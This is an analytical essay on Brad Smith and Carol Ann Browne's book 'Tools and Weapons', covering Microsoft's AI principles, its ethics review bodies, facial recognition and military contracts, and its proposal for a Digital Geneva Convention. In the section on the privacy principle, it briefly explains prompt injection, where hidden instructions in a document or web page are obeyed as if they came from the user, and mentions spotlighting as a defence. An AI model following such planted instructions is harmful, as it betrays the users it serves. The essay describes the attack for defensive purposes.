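# Brad Smith and Carol Ann Browne's "Tools and Weapons": Microsoft's view of the AI future

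## The book, its authors and its chapter on AI ethics

*Tools and Weapons: The Promise and the Peril of the Digital Age* is a book about technology and public policy by Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, and Carol Ann Browne, his chief of staff and head of executive communications. Penguin Press published it in the United States and Canada on 10 September 2019, with a foreword by Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates. Smith, a lawyer, joined the company in 1993 and became general counsel in 2002 and president in 2015. He leads more than 1,400 business, legal and corporate affairs staff in 56 countries, according to Microsoft's *Tools and Weapons* page. Browne joined Microsoft in 2010. They wrote the book together, but "I" in the text refers to Smith.

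The first edition has sixteen chapters. It opens in a data centre about 150 miles inland from Seattle, with 2 million square feet of floor space and rows of generators in case the nearby hydroelectric plant fails. Smith and Browne then discuss government demands for personal data, election interference, facial recognition and AI, as Kirkus Reviews (2019) noted. Most chapters follow a pattern that a GeekWire reviewer described. Smith takes a current topic, picks one or two of its hard problems, looks for a historical parallel or legal precedent, and then explains how Microsoft handled the matter or how he thinks industry and government should. In American University's review of the book, Max Jentsch gives the example of John Wilkes, the English journalist who fought unlawful searches in the 1760s and whose case Smith compares with modern disputes over private data.

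An updated paperback came out on 7 September 2021. According to NetGalley's *Tools and Weapons* listing, it has three new chapters, on cybersecurity, technology in the pandemic, and technology and nation-states ("digital sovereignty", meaning a state's control over the data and systems its people depend on). The cybersecurity chapter begins with SolarWinds, the operation in which Russian intelligence slipped malicious code into a routine software update and got into about 100 companies, including Microsoft, and about a dozen government agencies. None of the new chapters is about AI, so the book's account of AI largely dates from 2019.

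### The claim about responsibility

The title *Tools and Weapons* refers to the idea that a tool can also be a weapon. A broom can sweep a floor or hit someone over the head, and a more powerful tool can do more good or more harm. Smith and Browne argue that digital technology has become both a tool and a weapon. It creates wealth and displaces jobs, and it connects people while giving authoritarian governments new ways to watch them. They expect AI to speed all of this up.

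Smith and Browne's central claim is that "when your technology changes the world, you bear a responsibility" to help deal with the world you have helped create. This responsibility does not depend on intent. Smith's example, quoted in AI and Faith's *Tools and Weapons* review, is Facebook before the 2016 US election. The company had not designed its services for foreign governments to disrupt a democracy, but it had also built nothing that could prevent or even recognise such activity. Smith thinks this kind of misuse is inevitable for any successful technology, so he objects to growing first and dealing with the consequences later.

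Smith came to this view through Microsoft's legal troubles. In the late 1990s the US Department of Justice sued the company for abusing its monopoly in personal computer software. A trial judge ordered the company broken up in 2000. An appeals court threw out that order the next year but upheld the finding that Microsoft had broken the law, and Microsoft then settled. Smith spent much of the following decade making peace with governments and competitors. Gates writes in the foreword that Smith persuaded him and many others at Microsoft that they "needed to take a different approach".

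In the final chapter Smith lists three lessons from those years:

- Microsoft had to accept that governments, customers, the industry and the public now expected more of it, and had to take on more responsibility whether or not a law required it.
- Its people had to get out and listen, understand how others saw the company, and solve small problems before they grew out of control.
- It needed a more principled approach, one that kept the entrepreneurial culture but joined it to principles that staff could discuss inside the company and in public.

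The third lesson leads most directly to Microsoft's AI principles. But all three come from a company that got hurt, and they show that a dominant firm that ignores everyone else will suffer for it. That makes responsibility prudent, but the claim about responsibility is a moral one and should bind even a firm that could get away with ignoring it. Smith partly connects the two by arguing that companies can do well while doing more for society. In 2019 he could point to his own employer, then the only company worth more than a trillion dollars, as AI and Faith's reviewer remarked. One very rich firm is weak evidence for a general rule. Smith and Browne also want governments to act, because they say no major industry since the industrial revolution has fully regulated itself.

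### Reception

Microsoft or the publisher selected most of the praise still in circulation. Microsoft's *What people are saying about the new book 'Tools and Weapons'* (2019) includes *Rolling Stone*'s judgement that this was "not the typical vanity project" of a corporate leader. Chuck Cosson, who worked at Microsoft in 2006 on its response to Chinese censorship, instead compared it to the books political candidates often publish to tell their story, set out their positions and show that they can lead. In *Tool Without A Handle*, he called *Tools and Weapons* "essentially that, but for a corporation". He found too much corporate polish in places and some of the prescriptions "a bit anodyne", as if coming together to work on a problem were already a solution. He still endorsed the approach and thought Microsoft deserved credit for being open about what it had learned.

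As a reason to value the book, Cosson also noted that thousands of technology firms face the same questions, and that few of them have the resources to sue a government, meet hundreds of interested groups or get an audience with the Pope. But if responsibility in Smith's sense takes that kind of money and access, his account describes what a very large company can do and offers much less to smaller ones.

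Jentsch, then a recent graduate in foreign policy, called the book "fantastic" but objected that Smith dwells on how much faster and more effective the private sector is than government without showing how to correct the imbalance. He argued that voters should fix gridlock in Congress and that large corporations should not work around it. The GeekWire reviewer, who had spent ten years in security and privacy at Microsoft, wanted every legislator to read the book. He also thought it weak on security, because Smith writes about thwarting attacks but says little about building safer software or how much Microsoft's security work depends on outside partners. Kirkus wrote that the book "raises more questions than answers". None of these reviewers was hostile. Cosson's complaint matters most for AI, where a set of agreeable principles could easily turn out to be anodyne.

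### What computers should do

The chapter on AI and ethics is titled "Don't ask what computers can do, ask what they should do," which is also its argument. On a Microsoft Research podcast (2020), Smith explained that AI gives machines the power to make decisions that only people could make before. With an ordinary tool, a person makes the decisions, so it is enough to ask whether the tool works. But when a machine decides who gets a loan or which patient needs attention first, it can work exactly as its engineers intended and still be making a decision that nobody should have handed to it. Smith prefers the word "responsible" to "ethical" for the same reason, and wants it to cover human rights and the rule of law as well as the developer's conscience. In a talk at Princeton, he suggested a kind of Hippocratic oath for people who build AI, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly.

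The chapter then presents the six principles that Microsoft adopted in 2018. That year the company also published *The Future Computed*, a short book on AI and society with a foreword by Smith and Harry Shum. Shum and Eric Horvitz led the researchers who worked on the principles with Smith's legal and policy staff. The principles are broad enough to need examples, and Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives several from the company's later products.

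Fairness concerns how a system distributes opportunities, resources or information. A lending model that learned from past decisions and turns down sound applicants from one neighbourhood would be unfair. Reliability and safety means that a system should work in different conditions, including ones its makers did not plan for. Microsoft found that nearly one in five health-related conversations with Copilot, its general-purpose assistant, involve someone assessing their own symptoms, so a bad answer can harm someone's health. Privacy and security covers attacks specific to AI, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Microsoft's engineers use a technique called spotlighting to help a model distinguish trusted from untrusted text.

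Under inclusiveness, Smith mentions the billion people in the world who have some kind of disability. Inclusiveness also applies to language, and Microsoft helped launch a public ranking of speech recognition systems that covers 39 African languages, which most such systems handle badly or not at all. In Smith's account, these first four principles depend on the other two. One of those is transparency, because people can't have confidence in the rest unless they can see how a system works and what it can do. A small practical example is attaching a record of origin to an AI-generated image so that viewers can check where it came from.

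Smith calls accountability the bedrock. It requires machines to remain accountable to people, and the people who make the machines to remain accountable to everyone else. An approval gate is a current example of the first requirement. It stops an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a user's behalf) before a sensitive or irreversible step until a person agrees. The second requirement is harder to build into software. Smith and Browne write that whether the world will achieve both "may be one of the defining questions of our generation". Smith quoted the line in his 2023 foreword to Microsoft's report *Governing AI* and observed that people were by then discussing the question around dinner tables.

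According to Kirkus's reviewer, the book also discusses the "specter" of AI so self-directed that the singularity arrives, which the review describes as the long-imagined point where machines have no real need for people. The question of accountability is related but broader, since it applies both to a machine that nobody can stop and to ordinary scoring software whose owner will not explain it.

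### From principles to procedures

A committee called Aether, short for "AI and ethics in engineering and research", was the first internal body meant to apply the principles. Horvitz, in *Aether Committee*, dates its founding by himself and Smith to 2016, while Microsoft gives 2017 for its launch. Aether brought together specialists in engineering, law, ethics and policy from across the company. Its most consequential invention was probably the review of "sensitive uses". A proposed product or customer project goes to special review if its use or misuse has a significant probability of doing any of the following:

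- causing a person serious physical or psychological injury;
- damaging a person's legal position or life opportunities, for example access to credit, schooling, work or housing;
- restricting a person's human rights, such as privacy or peaceful assembly.

Reviewers then examine the case, compare it with earlier decisions and write guidance for the product team. In the early years, hard cases went to the full committee, and sometimes to Microsoft's senior leadership, with several options and their drawbacks. Horvitz reports that the reviews led the company to decline some customer engagements and limit others. He is describing his own committee, so this is not independent evidence, but a review that can stop a sale goes beyond stating values. In 2019 Aether helped to create the Office of Responsible AI, which took over reviewing cases and writing company rules, and Aether went back to giving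 advice.

Smith said in 2020 that articulating the principles "is not sufficient to operationalize them". He said a company would also need policies, development standards, training, ways to measure compliance, and compliance systems, all at global scale. Two years later Microsoft (2022) published its Responsible AI Standard, which the Office of Responsible AI wrote with Aether's experts. The Standard breaks each principle into parts that a team can act on. For accountability, these include impact assessments, rules for managing data, and human oversight, as TechInformed reported. The Standard led Microsoft to withdraw automated tools that inferred a person's emotional state, gender or age from the face, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

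In March 2023 the technology newsletter Platformer reported in *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that Microsoft had dismissed its entire ethics and society team as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company. According to Popular Science's *Microsoft lays off entire AI ethics team*, the team had once had 30 members, but a reorganisation in October 2022 had reduced it to seven. The team worked alongside product designers in the AI organisation, and its last projects included work on the risks of building technology from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, into Microsoft's software. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI. It said its overall investment in responsible AI was growing and thanked the team for its "trailblazing work".

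Accounts differ on how much Microsoft lost by dismissing the team. A former member, quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft Axes AI Ethics And Society Team As Part Of Mass Layoffs*, said that colleagues would look at the office's principles and not know how they applied, and that the team's job had been to show them and to make rules where none existed. Three years earlier, Smith had called this step from principle to practice the biggest challenge. However, OpenAI's models still received scrutiny. Horvitz describes a cross-company study of GPT-4, the model behind Microsoft's new products, that gave the product team guidance months before the general release. Former employees have reason to rate their own work highly, and Microsoft had reason to play down the cuts. Still, the company let go of the ethics specialists closest to its designers just as it was rushing its most powerful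 AI products to the public, which is hard to reconcile with Smith's second lesson, about dealing with problems while they are small.

By 2026 the formal system had grown a great deal. In its latest transparency report, released on 1 September 2026, Microsoft counted more than 450 sensitive-use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, over 30% of them for AI agents, and nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features. These figures measure the number of reviews but not how often reviewers turned a project down or made a team change it, which would be a better test of whether the principles constrain Microsoft's work.

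Microsoft also rebuilt the Standard that year. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the new version has core requirements that always apply and further ones for particular situations, and it distinguishes between models, the platforms that serve them and finished applications. The six principles have not changed since 2018, but the company now plans for a different kind of failure. In the year to mid-2026, it revised the rules for its most capable models to address loss of control, reasoning that people are more likely to lose effective control over more capable agents.

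## Facial recognition and military AI

In June 2018, while the US government was separating children from their parents at the Mexican border, Microsoft employees noticed a company blog post from that January. In it, Microsoft praised its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, and said its cloud could help ICE speed up facial recognition. More than 100 employees signed an open letter to the chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to *CEO Satya Nadella Says He's Against Family Separation* (Bach, 2018). Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract* reproduces the letter. The signatories wanted Nadella to cancel the $19.4 million contract, turn away clients who violate international human rights law, and open the company's government contracts to review.

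Microsoft condemned the separations but kept the contract. Jason Zander, a vice president in the cloud business, told staff that the work for ICE covered email, calendars, messaging and documents, with no AI involved. This was much less sinister than the January post had implied. But the employees' objection still applied, because they opposed providing the "technical undergirding" for an agency that was enforcing an inhumane policy, whether that meant facial recognition or email.

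### "No one elected us"

In a passage of the book that Cosson quotes, Smith replies that "no one elected us" and that it seemed "not just odd but undemocratic" to want technology companies to police the government. He had made the argument at more length in a post that Microsoft (2018) published a month after the protest. He wrote that it was more sensible for elected governments to regulate companies than the reverse. He added that if one company refuses, a government can buy from another, so only a law can settle the matter. Smith and Browne also reject cutting off the immigration authorities, which would have crippled the agencies' operations.

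The argument is strongest on that last point. A handful of companies run the computers that governments depend on, and a company that could switch off an agency whenever it disliked a policy would hold real power over voters' choices. The argument is a much weaker reason to sign or renew a contract. A supplier that declines to sell isn't policing anyone, and Microsoft has no more of a mandate from voters to work for ICE than to refuse.

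Microsoft didn't follow the argument consistently. In the same July post, Smith disclosed that the company had turned down some requests for facial recognition because of the risk to human rights. Apparently, Microsoft would decline a particular dangerous use but wouldn't withdraw ordinary services from a government over objections to its policies. That distinction is defensible, though Smith himself noted that while a company can control a finished facial recognition service fairly tightly, it has much less control over customers who build their own systems on its general computing infrastructure.

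### Bias, privacy and surveillance

The book identifies three harms from facial recognition. Smith had proposed a legal remedy for each in December 2018, in a speech at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and in a Microsoft post published the same day, *Facial recognition*. The transcript of the event, Brookings' *Facial Recognition* (2018), also reports a survey of 2,000 internet users, in which 50% viewed the software unfavourably and 27% favourably.

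Smith began with bias, because some systems made more mistakes with women and people of colour. He wanted the law to require vendors to document what their products can and can't do, and to let independent testers test those products through a programming interface. He pointed out that one influential state could achieve this for everybody, since test data available in one place is available everywhere. He also wanted trained people to review a match before anyone acted on it in a way that could affect a person's freedom, privacy or other rights.

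To protect privacy, Smith proposed that businesses post conspicuous notices wherever they identify people by their faces. Entering after such a notice would count as consent. To limit mass surveillance, he proposed that police get a court order before using facial recognition to follow a specified person through public places, except in an emergency that threatened death or serious injury. He thought faces deserved as much protection as phones, and borrowed the reasoning of *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 case in which the Supreme Court required a warrant for phone records that show where someone has been.

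Independent testing was probably the best of these ideas. Walking into a store past a facial recognition sign is weak consent, particularly if every supermarket in town puts up the same sign, and Smith conceded at Brookings that he was offering a limited step. Human review works only if the reviewer is willing to doubt the software. Police in North Dakota had a woman extradited after an AI-assisted identification and later acknowledged errors, including their reliance on a partner agency's AI tools.

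The court-order rule also has a large gap. It covers following a known person over time, but not photographing a stranger once and searching a database for a name, which police would obviously want to do. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Washington replied to Smith within days. Its *The best way to prevent a surveillance state* (2018) credited him with seeing the dangers but argued that the answer was to not build such systems.

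### Gender Shades and later tests

Much of the evidence on bias came from *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and sorted the faces by sex and by skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. They then tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces as male or female. Microsoft's product had the lowest overall error rate of the three, but its error rates differed widely between groups.

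| Group | Microsoft's error rate, *Gender Shades* | Microsoft's error rate, re-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test after Microsoft had updated its product. They also tested Amazon's, which the first study had left out, and found that it misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. Public testing therefore seems to have pushed the companies it named to improve, as Smith hoped, but to have done little for one it didn't name. However, the re-audit used the same photographs, and a company can improve more on a known benchmark than it does in general.

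Both studies tested how well systems guess a person's sex, a feature Microsoft stopped offering in 2022, rather than how well they identify people. The main source on identification is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests algorithms that companies submit. Smith told the Brookings audience that Microsoft's algorithms had ranked at or near the top in November 2018, and that the company believed in regulation "not because we're behind, but because we are ahead".

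A year later NIST published a study of 189 algorithms. In one-to-one matching, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, many of them falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed much smaller gaps. In NIST's continuing tests, the leading systems now miss the right person in well under 1% of searches through millions of police mugshots, though many algorithms still produce false matches at very different rates for people from different parts of the world. Blurry images from street cameras are also harder to match than mugshots. Better accuracy doesn't reduce Smith's third harm, because a more accurate system makes it easier for a government to track everyone.

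### What Microsoft would and wouldn't sell

Alongside his proposals for legislation, Smith announced six principles for facial recognition: fairness, transparency, accountability, non-discrimination, notice and consent, and lawful surveillance. They are separate from Microsoft's six general AI principles, and their wording varies in strength. Microsoft would "encourage" private customers to seek consent, but it would prohibit unlawful discrimination in its terms of service and would not deploy the technology where it believed surveillance would put democratic freedoms at risk.

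The best-known refusal became public in April 2019, when Reuters reported that a California law enforcement agency had wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras to scan the face of anyone they stopped. Microsoft declined because it expected the software to misidentify women and minorities more often, which would lead officers to hold innocent people for questioning. Smith said the company had also refused to put the technology on cameras across the capital of a country that the monitoring group Freedom House rated "not free". Microsoft had agreed to supply the technology to an American prison.

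The California decision is hard to reconcile with "no one elected us". The agency answered to an elected government, and Microsoft overruled it on a question of policing. Microsoft was probably right, given the error rates, but it acted as the kind of check that Smith said companies shouldn't be. His proposal to require a court order for continuous tracking wouldn't have stopped the agency, because a roadside scan isn't continuous.

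Washington, Microsoft's home state, passed a law close to Smith's proposals in March 2020. Its sponsor, state senator Joe Nguyen, also worked for Microsoft. The law requires state and local agencies to publish an accountability report before they use facial recognition. It also requires vendors to allow independent testing and trained people to review decisions with serious consequences. Except in emergencies, police need a warrant for ongoing surveillance or real-time identification. The warrant requirement for real-time identification goes beyond Smith's proposal. Smith called the law a breakthrough. The ACLU of Washington, which wanted a moratorium, objected that the law told agencies how to use the technology without giving the communities under surveillance the power to refuse it. An agency could use a match in deciding on someone's housing or health care, as long as a person reviewed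 the decision.

That June, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition business and Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its product. Smith then said that Microsoft did not sell facial recognition to US police departments and would not until the country had a national law grounded in human rights. The promise didn't mention federal agencies. Within a week the ACLU released emails showing that Microsoft had pitched the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration a few years earlier.

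In 2022 Microsoft began requiring customers to apply for access to its facial recognition service and name an approved use. Its terms also prohibit use by or for US police departments. In 2024 it extended the police ban to facial recognition done with OpenAI's models on its cloud. Congress still hasn't passed the law that Smith set as his condition. STPP (2026), a University of Michigan policy programme, describes bills and open letters from federal lawmakers that have had little effect.

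Meanwhile the federal government has adopted facial recognition widely without such a law. Hendrix (2026) reported for Tech Policy Press that the Department of Homeland Security's latest inventory lists more than 200 AI uses, at least 23 of which involve facial recognition or other biometric identification. Since at least May 2025, ICE agents have had roughly what the California agency wanted, but on a national scale. An app called Mobile Fortify lets them photograph a person and search government databases for the face or fingerprints. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that agents have used it more than 100,000 times, including on children, according to Bayoumi's *ICE's surveillance app is a techno-authoritarian nightmare*.

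The department names the Japanese company NEC as the app's supplier, which supports Smith's warning that one company's restraint won't stop a determined government. But Microsoft still does the kind of work for ICE that its employees objected to in 2018. *The Guardian* reported in February 2026 that ICE had more than tripled the data it stored in Microsoft's cloud in six months. Microsoft replied that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians and that it did not believe ICE was doing this.

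### The military as a customer

Microsoft had fewer reservations about working with the armed forces. In October 2018 it was bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon contract worth up to $10 billion to move the military's computing to the cloud. In Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018), Smith argued that the people who defend the United States should have the country's best technology, including Microsoft's. He wrote that AI raises new ethical questions about weapons, and that Microsoft wanted to help answer them through democratic processes, which he thought it could do better as a supplier than from outside. Employees who disagreed could ask to move to other work.

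The claim about influence is the most important of these and the hardest to check, because Smith's post does not name any military use that Microsoft would refuse. A few weeks later, at a defence forum in California, he promised the military "all the technology we create. Full stop", according to MSPoweruser's *Despite employee objections, Microsoft confirm they will provide the US Military*.

Employees had already published an anonymous letter against the bid. In extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *An open letter to Microsoft*, they wrote that they had not joined the company to end lives, and asked what violent uses its AI principles ruled out. They also asked how engineers building a general cloud service could tell whether it was helping someone profile, spy or kill. According to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*, the letter also quoted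 a Pentagon official who had said JEDI was about "increasing the lethality of our department".

The employees answered the objection that another company would simply take the contract by saying that workers there should refuse too. They added that "a race to the bottom is not an ethical position", a line that appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*. That December, Smith also warned of a "race to the bottom" in facial recognition, which he thought justified legislation and restraint until it came. On JEDI, he called for public debate but not for Microsoft to hold back in the meantime.

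Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, partly because it couldn't be sure the contract would fit its AI principles, which then barred weapons. It also lacked some of the necessary security clearances. Google removed the bar on weapons in 2025. Microsoft won JEDI in October 2019, but after a long legal challenge from Amazon, the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 and later divided a successor among four companies, including Microsoft and Google. Microsoft employees also petitioned against selling HoloLens augmented-reality headsets to the army (Fortune, 2019). Nadella replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from institutions that democracies had elected to protect their freedoms.

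### Weapons that choose their targets

A lethal autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without a human deciding on that attack. Smith and Browne consider "meaningful human control", a phrase used by campaigners against such weapons, an essential subject for international rules. While promoting the book in September 2019, Smith said these weapons would spread to many countries and that a convention should stop machines from deciding "who to kill", according to Computing's *Microsoft president Brad Smith calls for international convention*. He called this a digital Geneva Convention, reusing the name of his 2017 proposal for a treaty on cyberattacks. In *Microsoft president Brad Smith warns A.I. could be weaponized*, Taylor (2023) reported that Smith was still arguing that humans must always stay in control of powerful AI so that nobody can turn it into a weapon.

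Smith has also put the point much more weakly. In his 2018 post on the military, he wrote that no military wants to wake up and find that machines have started a war. Hardly anyone would disagree, and a rule against machines starting wars would still allow a drone to pick its own targets in a war that humans had started.

Microsoft's limits on military customers faced their first serious test in August 2025, when *The Guardian* and the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft had said in May that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report, it opened a second review. In September, Smith told staff that the company had found support for parts of the reporting and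 had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country.

Microsoft did refuse an elected government's military, over ordinary cloud storage, the kind of product Smith had said was hard to police. It learned of the surveillance from journalists, because it doesn't look at what customers store. That is a reasonable privacy rule, but it means a ban on mass surveillance depends heavily on leaks. The refusal was narrow, since Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military. Protesters had set up an encampment at its headquarters that August, and KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that the organisers were still demanding that it cut those ties a year later.

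Early in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set the kind of limit on military use that Microsoft had avoided in 2018. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use them for any lawful purpose, and its officials argued that a private company shouldn't dictate terms to the military, which is close to Smith's own argument about ICE. When Anthropic kept refusing, the Pentagon labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain, which threatened its business with other defence contractors.

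Microsoft backed Anthropic in court in March. In its brief, it asked the judge to suspend the designation and said that American AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or put the country in a position where machines could start a war on their own. This was a notable stand for a company with so much Pentagon business, but it also served Microsoft's interests. Microsoft had invested in Anthropic and built Claude into its own products, and it complained partly about the cost of removing Claude. On weapons, Microsoft returned to the weaker formulation about starting a war. Anthropic's condition was stricter, and Microsoft has not publicly adopted it for its own sales.

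A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The convention that Smith called urgent in 2019 still does not exist. A group of government experts at the United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 under the existing Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a single state can block them. Many governments favour banning weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and regulating the rest. More than 150 states backed a General Assembly resolution in late 2025 that urged the experts to finish their work, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The group's mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026, and it left open whether the agreement would be binding.

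## The call for regulation and a Digital Geneva Convention

The talks on autonomous weapons show the risk of requiring every state to agree. In the book's final chapter, Smith and Browne propose starting with the states that are ready. They point out that digital technology has developed for decades with far less regulation than railways, telephones, cars or television, and with little self-regulation either. They don't expect the technology industry to be the first major industry to regulate itself fully.

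They then argue that governments will have to work together to regulate a technology "bigger than themselves". But many disputes about technology concern privacy, free expression and human rights, on which countries disagree. So they propose coalitions of the willing, in which governments and companies agree on rules without waiting for every country to join. On questions of rights, they expect the members to be democracies, of which they count about 75, with nearly four billion people. These governments would also have to accept limits on their own conduct. Smith and Browne think technology executives worry too much about overregulation. Writing in 2019, they saw "a lot more talk than action" and considered slow governments the greater danger.

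The historical claim is true but fairly weak. An industry that can't regulate everything about itself may still regulate a good deal, so history supports having some law but doesn't settle how much. Regulation also doesn't always need many governments. Companies that want to sell in a large market have to follow its rules, as the European Union has shown with privacy and AI. International agreement matters most when the offender is another government, which no national regulator can control, and Smith's most ambitious proposal was for that case.

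### What the convention would require

Smith proposed a Digital Geneva Convention at a security conference in San Francisco in February 2017. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in wartime, and he wanted a treaty to protect them from governments' cyberattacks in peacetime. As set out in Microsoft's *The need for a Digital Geneva Convention* (2017), states would promise to:

- avoid cyberattacks on the private sector and critical infrastructure;
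- stop using hacking to steal intellectual property;
- help companies detect, contain and recover from attacks;
- report software flaws to the companies that can fix them, and not stockpile, sell or exploit them.

The last promise is probably the hardest for a government to make. Intelligence agencies break into their targets' computers through flaws that the software maker doesn't know about, so an agency that reported every flaw it found would lose one of its main tools.

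Smith also wanted the industry to promise to act as a "Digital Switzerland" that protects customers everywhere and helps no government attack anyone. Companies would supply security patches to all their users and work together against attacks by states. He took the idea to the United Nations in Geneva that November and compared the companies' role to that of the medics and volunteers who help the wounded, as CyberScoop (2017) reported.

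Finally, an independent organisation would investigate attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. Its experts would come from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Smith modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, though he admitted that the analogy was imperfect. Nuclear inspectors visit known sites under agreements with the states that own them, whereas investigators of a cyberattack have to identify someone who is hiding, often using secret intelligence that governments don't want to publish.

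### WannaCry as a test

Three months after Smith's speech, a program called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers and demanding payment to unlock them. It spread by itself through a flaw in Windows file sharing. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had found the flaw and built a tool to exploit it, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

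Under Smith's convention, the NSA would have had to report the flaw when it found it. *The Washington Post* reported in May 2017 that the agency had used the flaw for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a patch that March, but many customers had not installed it by May. A warning years earlier would have given them more time. Microsoft also fell short of the promise it wanted companies to make. It had a patch for Windows XP, which it no longer supported, but until the attack it gave the patch only to customers who paid for extended support.

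In December 2017 the United States publicly blamed North Korea, with support from Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan. Microsoft and Facebook disrupted the hackers' tools and accounts. Smith and Browne present this joint response as an early coalition of the willing. It took seven months, and the governments kept much of their evidence secret, so an independent investigator might have persuaded more people. But North Korea was very unlikely to sign the convention, and public blame didn't stop it. The FBI held it responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency in February 2025. The most useful part of the treaty here would have been the duty it placed on the United States, a democracy that Smith and Browne would want in their coalition.

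Smith and Browne accept that some states will break the rules. They note that this objection to arms control is more than a century old, and reply that the rest of the world can respond more effectively to violations when a rule exists. An agreement that Smith cited in 2017 is a reasonable test of this claim. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal companies' intellectual property by hacking, and the G20 countries adopted the same principle two months later. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. The agreement gave them a specific commitment to cite, as Smith and Browne would predict, but it didn't make China comply.

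### What governments and companies agreed

*Microsoft Wants a Digital Geneva Convention*, a comment in a University of Michigan law journal, judged that the promise between companies was perhaps the part of the proposal most likely to succeed, because companies can adopt standards faster than states can. In April 2018, 34 companies, including Microsoft and Facebook, signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, but Amazon, Apple and Google did not. The signatories promised not to help governments attack "innocent citizens and enterprises", which was narrower than Smith's earlier pledge not to help any government attack anyone. Microsoft could hardly have kept the broader pledge while offering the US military all the technology it makes.

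Neutrality also proved difficult in practice. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft helped defend Ukrainian networks, moved Ukrainian government data to its cloud and suspended new sales in Russia. These actions departed from Swiss-style neutrality, though many people would think they were right.

France launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018 with the initial support of 51 governments. Its supporters endorsed principles such as protecting civilians, infrastructure and elections, but took on no legal obligations. The United States, China and Russia did not sign on at the time. Smith and Browne concede that these early coalitions had "critical omissions" and argue that others will join later. The United States joined in 2021, but China and Russia have not.

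The treaty has made little progress. In 2015, a UN group of government experts recommended voluntary norms, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. In April 2017, Smith (2017) wrote that a convention would take time and welcomed a G7 declaration as a step towards it. That summer, the next UN expert group failed to agree on a report. Later groups reaffirmed the voluntary norms in 2021, and in July 2025 member states agreed to set up a permanent forum to continue the talks from 2026. Member states have not created an independent body to attribute attacks.

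Russia pressed for a binding treaty in these talks, while the United States and its allies mostly preferred to apply existing law and voluntary norms. This is awkward for Smith and Browne's strategy, which relied on those democracies to lead. A separate UN convention adopted in December 2024 deals with cybercrime and does not restrict attacks by states. Microsoft criticised its drafts for giving governments too much power to demand data.

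### Microsoft's own security failures

In 2023 Chinese state hackers broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that they breached 22 organisations and the email accounts of hundreds of individuals, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. About 60,000 of the stolen emails came from the State Department, according to Urgent Communications' *Microsoft Exchange state-linked hack entirely preventable, cyber review board finds*. The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge proof that a user had logged in. Microsoft could not establish how they got it. The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did.

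In April 2024, the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that examined major attacks, published its findings on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack. It blamed a "cascade of Microsoft's avoidable errors" and called the company's security culture inadequate, in a passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* (2024). The board also found that Microsoft had given too little priority to security investment and risk management.

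These findings expose a gap in the 2017 proposal. Smith had asked companies to defend customers, patch flaws and share information, but he had not proposed any binding duty to build secure products. The convention probably wouldn't have prevented the attack either. States have never given up spying on each other's officials, and China would have had to agree not to break into a private email provider to do it.

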